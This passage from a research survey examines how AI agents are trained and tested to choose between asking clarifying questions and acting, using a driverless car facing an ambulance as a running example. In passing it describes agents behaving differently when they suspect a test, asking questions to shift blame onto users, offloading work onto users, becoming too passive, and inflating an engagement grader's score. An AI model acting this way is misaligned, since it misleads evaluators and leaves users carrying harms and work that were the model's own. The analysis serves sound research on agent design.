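Which response is best depends on the losses the designers choose. If the loss for a wrong move is 1,000 instead of 100, asking is best in both scenes, and the pair no longer separates agents that notice the ambulance from those that don't. Derner addressed this by repeating the analysis with ten other sets of losses. The test also needs many scenes. Even with 300 tasks, most scores on HiL-Bench's leaderboard have a margin of error of about five points either way, and four separate counts would be less certain than that.

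### Simulated people and recognisable tests

The test would not work if the simulated officer always answered instantly and correctly, because asking would then have an expected loss of zero in both scenes and an agent that always asked would get a perfect score. The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench is much like this, since it returns the exact missing fact and its answer time doesn't count. The simulated user in LHAW also has the missing information at hand.

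Real people are slower and less reliable, as the users of Electric Elves and Anthropic's testers showed. A realistic simulation would draw its answer times from records of real people and include wrong answers and silence. Suppose the officer doesn't answer one question in ten, and each time the car gives up after ten seconds and then holds for ten more. The expected loss of asking on the ordinary road rises from 2.8 to 3.9, so asking is still the best choice there, but by a smaller margin.

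Models may also notice that they are in a test and behave differently. A prompt that mentions a helpful colleague and a question tool strongly hints that the agent should ask, and Codex asked questions roughly nine times as often after its instructions changed. Paired scenes offer some protection against this effect, because an agent that responds to the hint by asking more will do worse in the scenes with an ambulance. They don't help if the agent weighs the stakes carefully only when it suspects a test.

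Designers can make the test harder to recognise by using scenes from real recordings and including many where the signal is clear. They can also compare the results with data from ordinary use, such as Anthropic's figures for how often Claude Code stops to ask. If an agent asks far more often in the test than in ordinary tasks of similar difficulty, the test is probably measuring how it behaves when it thinks it is expected to ask questions.

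## Training agents to choose among the responses

Whether an agent asks or guesses depends largely on its training. Developers usually train a language model partly on human preferences. Raters compare two replies to the same message, and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. This works for many skills, but it may also teach an agent to guess.

### Why raters may prefer a guess

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that raters may undervalue questions because they see only one reply at a time. To them, a question looks unfinished and therefore less helpful than a complete answer, even if that answer is based on a guess.

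Suppose five raters ask a model who won last year's football championship. Three mean American football and two mean soccer. If the model assumes American football, three raters get a correct answer and will probably prefer it to a clarifying question. But if all five could reply to the clarifying question and read the model's next answer, they could all get what they wanted.

Zhang and colleagues offered this explanation as speculation, but one of their experiments indirectly supports it. They trained three small models to ask better questions, using scores from software trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. One model clearly improved, and the other two hardly changed.

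### Judging a question by what follows it

Their remedy was to score a question by where it leads:

1. The model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer to a real search query that people have interpreted in different ways.
2. Simulated users, each with one interpretation in mind, reply to each question.
3. The model uses each reply to answer the original query.
4. Each question scores the share of users who ended up with the answer they expected. The direct answer gets a score in the same way, and it wins any tie.
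5. The model trains on pairs of these responses and learns to prefer the one with the higher score.

The researchers tested the method on 1,960 queries. The table shows results for models that always asked a question first, scored from 0 to 100 by comparing their answers with those the users expected.

| Base model | Before preference training | Trained on single-reply scores | Trained on later turns |
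|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |

When the Llama 2 model could choose between asking and answering, this training raised the share of queries it asked about from 12% to 56%. Its choices matched people's judgments of which queries were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, barely above the 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. It did better at not asking about queries it could already answer correctly (61.9% against 55.4%). The model seems to have learned when a question would help it, which is closer to estimating the value of information than to recognizing ambiguity.

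These models are long out of date, and they could ask only one question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. Their method rewards a reply *m* by the expected score of the whole conversation that it leads to:

reward(*m*) = E[task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement]

Tokens are the pieces of words that the user has to read and write, and λ sets the penalty for each. Another language model scores engagement from 0 to 1. Software estimates the average by simulating the next few turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. Looking two turns ahead balanced accuracy and the amount of computation well.

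Wu and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 in document writing, coding and mathematics. One trained version answered 16.5% of mathematics problems correctly and produced working code 13% of the time, compared with 12.5% and 11% for the same model when it was only told to ask questions. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, users of the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the original and finished 10.4% sooner. They also finished 15.6% sooner than users of the model that was only told to ask questions. Good questions can therefore save time even though each one adds a turn.

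The training also produced needless clarifying questions. On a reading task, a version trained on coding asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of clear ones directly, down from 90%. If 22 of every 100 questions are ambiguous, the training adds about 8 useful clarifying questions and 14 needless ones. The change is worthwhile only if the benefit of a useful clarifying question is at least 1.75 times the harm of a needless one.

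### Putting a price on questions

A more direct way to limit needless questions is to charge for them. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model called Gemma 2 with the reward

R = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer)

The model can guess one meaning, answer several at once, or ask a question. Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100, and α is the penalty in points for asking. If a question would raise expected accuracy by ten points, the model should ask when α is 2 but not when it is 20. Its instructions include both α and a second penalty, so it can learn to respond differently as they change.

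The researchers simulated many conversations about each query with different penalties. They picked the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all the query's meanings, and trained the model on good examples of that sequence. Averaging matters because a guess can succeed by luck, and training on lucky guesses would teach the model to gamble.

The next table shows how often the trained model asked a question in response to general-knowledge queries. The two Gemini models received only instructions that stated the penalties.

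| Price of a question | Trained model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 24% | 34% |
| 2 | 43% | 34% | 30% |
| 20 | 18% | 50% | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the price of asking rose. Newer models have replaced both Gemini models in the comparison, but the results show that an agent may not weigh a price even when its instructions mention one.

Berant and colleagues also checked individual queries, much as a test with paired scenes would. They looked at cases in which raising the penalty from 0 to 20 changed whether asking was best. The trained model made the right change in 62% of these cases for financial questions and 45% for general-knowledge queries.

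The driverless car could use the same method if its software recalculated the penalty for asking each time. A four-second question to the officer would carry a penalty of 2.8 on the ordinary road and 56 with the ambulance behind the car. Nobody has yet trained a car this way, and Berant and colleagues left estimating the penalties to later work.

A fixed penalty that the model can't see works less well. In *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026) found that subtracting the same amount for every request to the user made agents ask less but could make them worse at the task, because they stopped exploring. The researchers instead penalized agents for going back to the user twice in a row without gathering any information in between.

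Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, rewarded or penalized an agent's questions according to the effort they required from the user. The agent gained 0.05 if all its questions were easy to answer. It lost 0.1 for each question the simulated user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that required extra work from the user, such as reading code. After training, the agent asked questions in every session with a vague coding request, up from half before training, and still rarely asked when the request was precise. When trained without these effort-based rewards and penalties, it increasingly handed its own work to the user.

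### A threshold hidden in the reward

Any fixed reward for asking implies a threshold probability of ambiguity, above which asking has a higher expected reward than answering, whether or not the designers chose that threshold. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) gave a model 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and deducted 0.3 for not asking. They also deducted 0.3 for asking about a clear query and gave nothing for answering it directly.

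Asking therefore scores 0.6 higher than not asking on an ambiguous query and 0.3 lower on a clear one. If the model is unsure whether a query is ambiguous, asking has the higher expected score on this part of the reward whenever the probability of ambiguity is above 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or one third.

Li and colleagues added a reward for useful questions, equal to how much the user's reply raised the probability that a second model assigned to the correct answer. The second model stayed fixed during training, so the first couldn't raise its reward by changing how its questions were scored. The trained model asked a question in response to 87% of ambiguous financial queries and 26% of clear ones. A model trained only to imitate good conversations never asked any.

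Only 16% of the queries in that set were ambiguous, so in 100 queries the model would ask questions on 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones (26%). Most of its questions would be needless, despite the penalty.

### Comparing asking with carrying on

A good result after a question doesn't prove that the question helped, since the agent might have done as well without it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, built their training around this comparison. Their software stops a simulated conversation at one point, then runs it forward several times with a particular question and several times without:

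value of the question = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

If the agent succeeds in eight of ten runs when it asks the question and seven of ten when it doesn't, asking is worth 0.1, the difference between the two success rates, even though most of the runs in which it asked succeeded.

Huang and colleagues used the results to train both the agent and a small model that predicts the value of each question. The agent then asks only when the highest predicted value is above zero. Predictions go out of date as the agent improves, because it may learn to infer what it once had to ask. The researchers therefore kept updating them, which gave better average results than freezing them in all six comparisons. The method had the highest average score in all ten test settings, and on a travel task it beat the next-best method by 13.2 percentage points.

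The method needs a simulator that can return to the same moment, because a real officer can't forget a question and start again.

An agent can also make this comparison without being trained to. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that samples several possible questions and actions, estimates the value of the best of each, and asks only if the best question is still worth more after subtracting a penalty for asking. This avoids building a single penalty into the agent during training, but the sampling takes time, which a car with an ambulance behind it may not have.

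Capping the number of questions also works well. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited eight models to one to three questions per customer-service task. This cut the burden on users by 36–73%, and the models kept 86–94% of the task score they had earned with unlimited questions. But a cap doesn't teach an agent which questions to keep. The most efficient models, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6, gained more than twice as much from the same burden as any other model.

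Agents appear to learn what to ask more easily than when to stop asking. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) draws this conclusion about an agent trained from the consequences of its questions.

### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

All these methods let an agent learn by making mistakes, which is unacceptable when one mistake may be irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows when an agent can instead learn safely by asking a mentor.

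At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent's score is its chance of getting through every step without catastrophe, so the chances for the individual steps multiply. With a 0.1% risk at each step, the agent has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

The theory rests on three main assumptions. The mentor follows a fixed policy, which should itself be safe. That policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. And what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

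|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

Here μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in situation x, π(x) is what the mentor would do there, and π(x′) is what the mentor would do in situation x′. The last term is the distance between the two situations, and L limits how fast the risk can grow as that distance increases.

Plaut and colleagues proved that in the worst case, without the second assumption, an agent that asks the mentor for help on a share of steps that falls to zero will almost certainly cause a catastrophe if it runs long enough, even if the mentor never would.

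With all three, a fairly simple method works. The agent keeps a weighted list of policies that the mentor might be following. At random moments, it asks the mentor and uses the answer to correct the weights. Otherwise, it picks a policy from the list and checks whether it has seen the mentor take the action that policy proposes in a similar situation. It takes the action if it has, and asks the mentor if it hasn't.

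As the number of steps T grows, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. The share of steps on which it asks also falls towards zero, at least as fast as roughly

T^(−1/(4*n* + 2))

where *n* is the number of measurements that describe a situation. (This leaves out constants and a logarithm.) The decline can be very slow. With one measurement, the run must be 64 times as long to halve this limit on asking. With ten, it must be about four trillion times as long. The formula is an upper limit and a real agent might need far less help, but the proof doesn't promise it.

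*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to settings where actions permanently change what happens next. In these settings too, an agent can eventually do well while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps.

Both results are mathematical proofs, not trials on real machines. The original theory also leaves out the time an answer takes, because the mentor replies within the same step. A car at 40 kilometres an hour travels 44 metres in the four seconds it might take to ask a question and get an answer, and the catastrophe may happen in that time. The guarantee could still hold with a slow mentor if the agent always had a safe way to wait, but a car blocking an ambulance has no safe way to wait.

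### Training against the clock

None of the training rewards above penalizes an agent for the seconds a person takes to answer. The rewards are based on turns, words or effort, and the simulated users reply at once, so the training gives an agent no incentive to act differently in an emergency.

Schneider and colleagues trained a small model on games that paused for it, and it failed when the games ran at full speed. Training can also go wrong when human help comes late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) examines robots that learn from a person who takes over when the robots make mistakes. If the person steps in just before a robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on course. The paper proposes using the time and place of each intervention to work out which earlier actions were at fault.

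An obvious proposal is to train agents in a simulation whose clock keeps running while they think and while they wait for people to answer. The reward would subtract a penalty for every second of delay, including the time the agent spends reasoning.

Training should also vary how long people take to answer, and the agent needs clues to whether an answer will be quick. Suppose that on the ordinary road half of all officers answer in 4 seconds and half in 15. If the car can't tell them apart, it learns always to ask, because asking has an average expected loss of 6.65, slightly less than the 7 for holding. If the quick officers are the ones looking toward the car, and the car can see this, it can ask them and hold for the others, which lowers its average loss to 4.9.

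Training should include some simulated users who never answer. Sun and colleagues tried their trained agent with 33 programmers, some of whom complained that it went round in circles when they couldn't supply a detail. An agent also has to learn what to do while it waits for an answer, and it gets no practice at this if simulated users always reply at once. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent whose user is away should keep searching for the answer until five searches have failed. The burden of notifying the user shouldn't affect this choice, however large it was, because the agent can't undo it.

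### A fast rule and a slow model

A second proposal divides the work between a fast rule that keeps the situation safe within a fraction of a second and a slower model that works out what the person meant.

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 kilometres an hour, 43 metres from the stop line, when an officer raises an arm, and the car's slow model needs three seconds to interpret the gesture. If the car holds its speed for those three seconds, it will be 10 metres from the line and need 21 metres to stop with moderate braking. If a fast rule makes it brake gently at once (1.5 metres per second squared), it will be 16 metres from the line after three seconds and need only 7 metres to stop. If the officer meant "come", the car will have lost little time and can speed up again.

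Parts of this design already exist. Voice assistants use it on a small scale when they stop talking before they have worked out what a caller wants. In real-time games built by Wen and colleagues, an agent that ran a quick and a slow reasoner side by side did better under time pressure than an agent with only one of them. In 2025, the company Figure described Helix, a system for humanoid robots in which a large model interprets the scene several times a second and a smaller one controls the movements 200 times a second. DriveVLM-Dual (2024), a driving system, paired a slow vision-language model with a conventional planner, and its developers ran it on a production car.

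In the robot and the car, the fast part mainly carries out the slow part's latest plan. That is different from keeping things safe while the agent is unsure what a person means, so these systems provide little evidence of how well a rule for doing that would work.

The fast rule also needs a limit on how long it waits for the slow model. When the ambulance is behind a stationary car, even a slow model that was always right would have to finish within about 2.1 seconds, the same limit as for asking the officer a question. So the fast rule needs at least a rough measure of the stakes, or it will hold the car still while the slow model runs.

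### What agents may learn instead

An agent may learn to ask questions that shift blame to the user if its grader ignores any mistake the user approved. Suppose the agent is 99% sure which file to delete, a wrong deletion does 100 units of harm, and a question does 0.5. Acting has an expected harm of 1, while asking counts only 0.5 against the agent, so it learns to ask. But if users catch only 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the true expected harm of asking is about 1.4. The user is worse off and also gets the blame. This is a prediction from the incentives. The closest demonstrated case is the agent that relied on its users when Sun and colleagues removed the penalty on effort. Penalizing the agent for a wrong result even when the user approved it would remove the incentive.

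Agents can learn to be too passive. Yao and colleagues demonstrated a mild form of this, in which a flat penalty made agents ask too little to do the task well. A grader that penalizes wrong moves but not delay can easily create a worse form. The car will get excellent scores by learning to hold whenever it has any doubt.

**Rules that fit only the training stakes.** An agent trained only on the ordinary road, with officers who answer in four seconds, should learn to ask. But asking raises its expected loss by 26 when the ambulance is behind it. Training with several different penalties helps, and Berant and colleagues' model adjusted sensibly to penalties it had never seen. Those penalties lay between ones it had seen, so the result is weak evidence about an emergency far outside the training range.

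CollabLLM's reward included a language model grader's rating of how engaging the conversation was. In document writing, training raised this rating from 62 to 92 out of 100. People liked the result too, so the training didn't simply fool the grader, but the documents' similarity to the intended ones rose only from 35.0 to 36.8.

Simulated users can mislead in the same way. During training, Sun and colleagues' agent almost never asked questions that demanded much effort. With real programmers, it asked more such questions than the untrained model did, partly because the simulator was wrong about what people find hard. The programmers still said that it asked about the right number of questions in 79% of sessions, and they rated it 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. However, they had volunteered for a study and were not dealing with an emergency.
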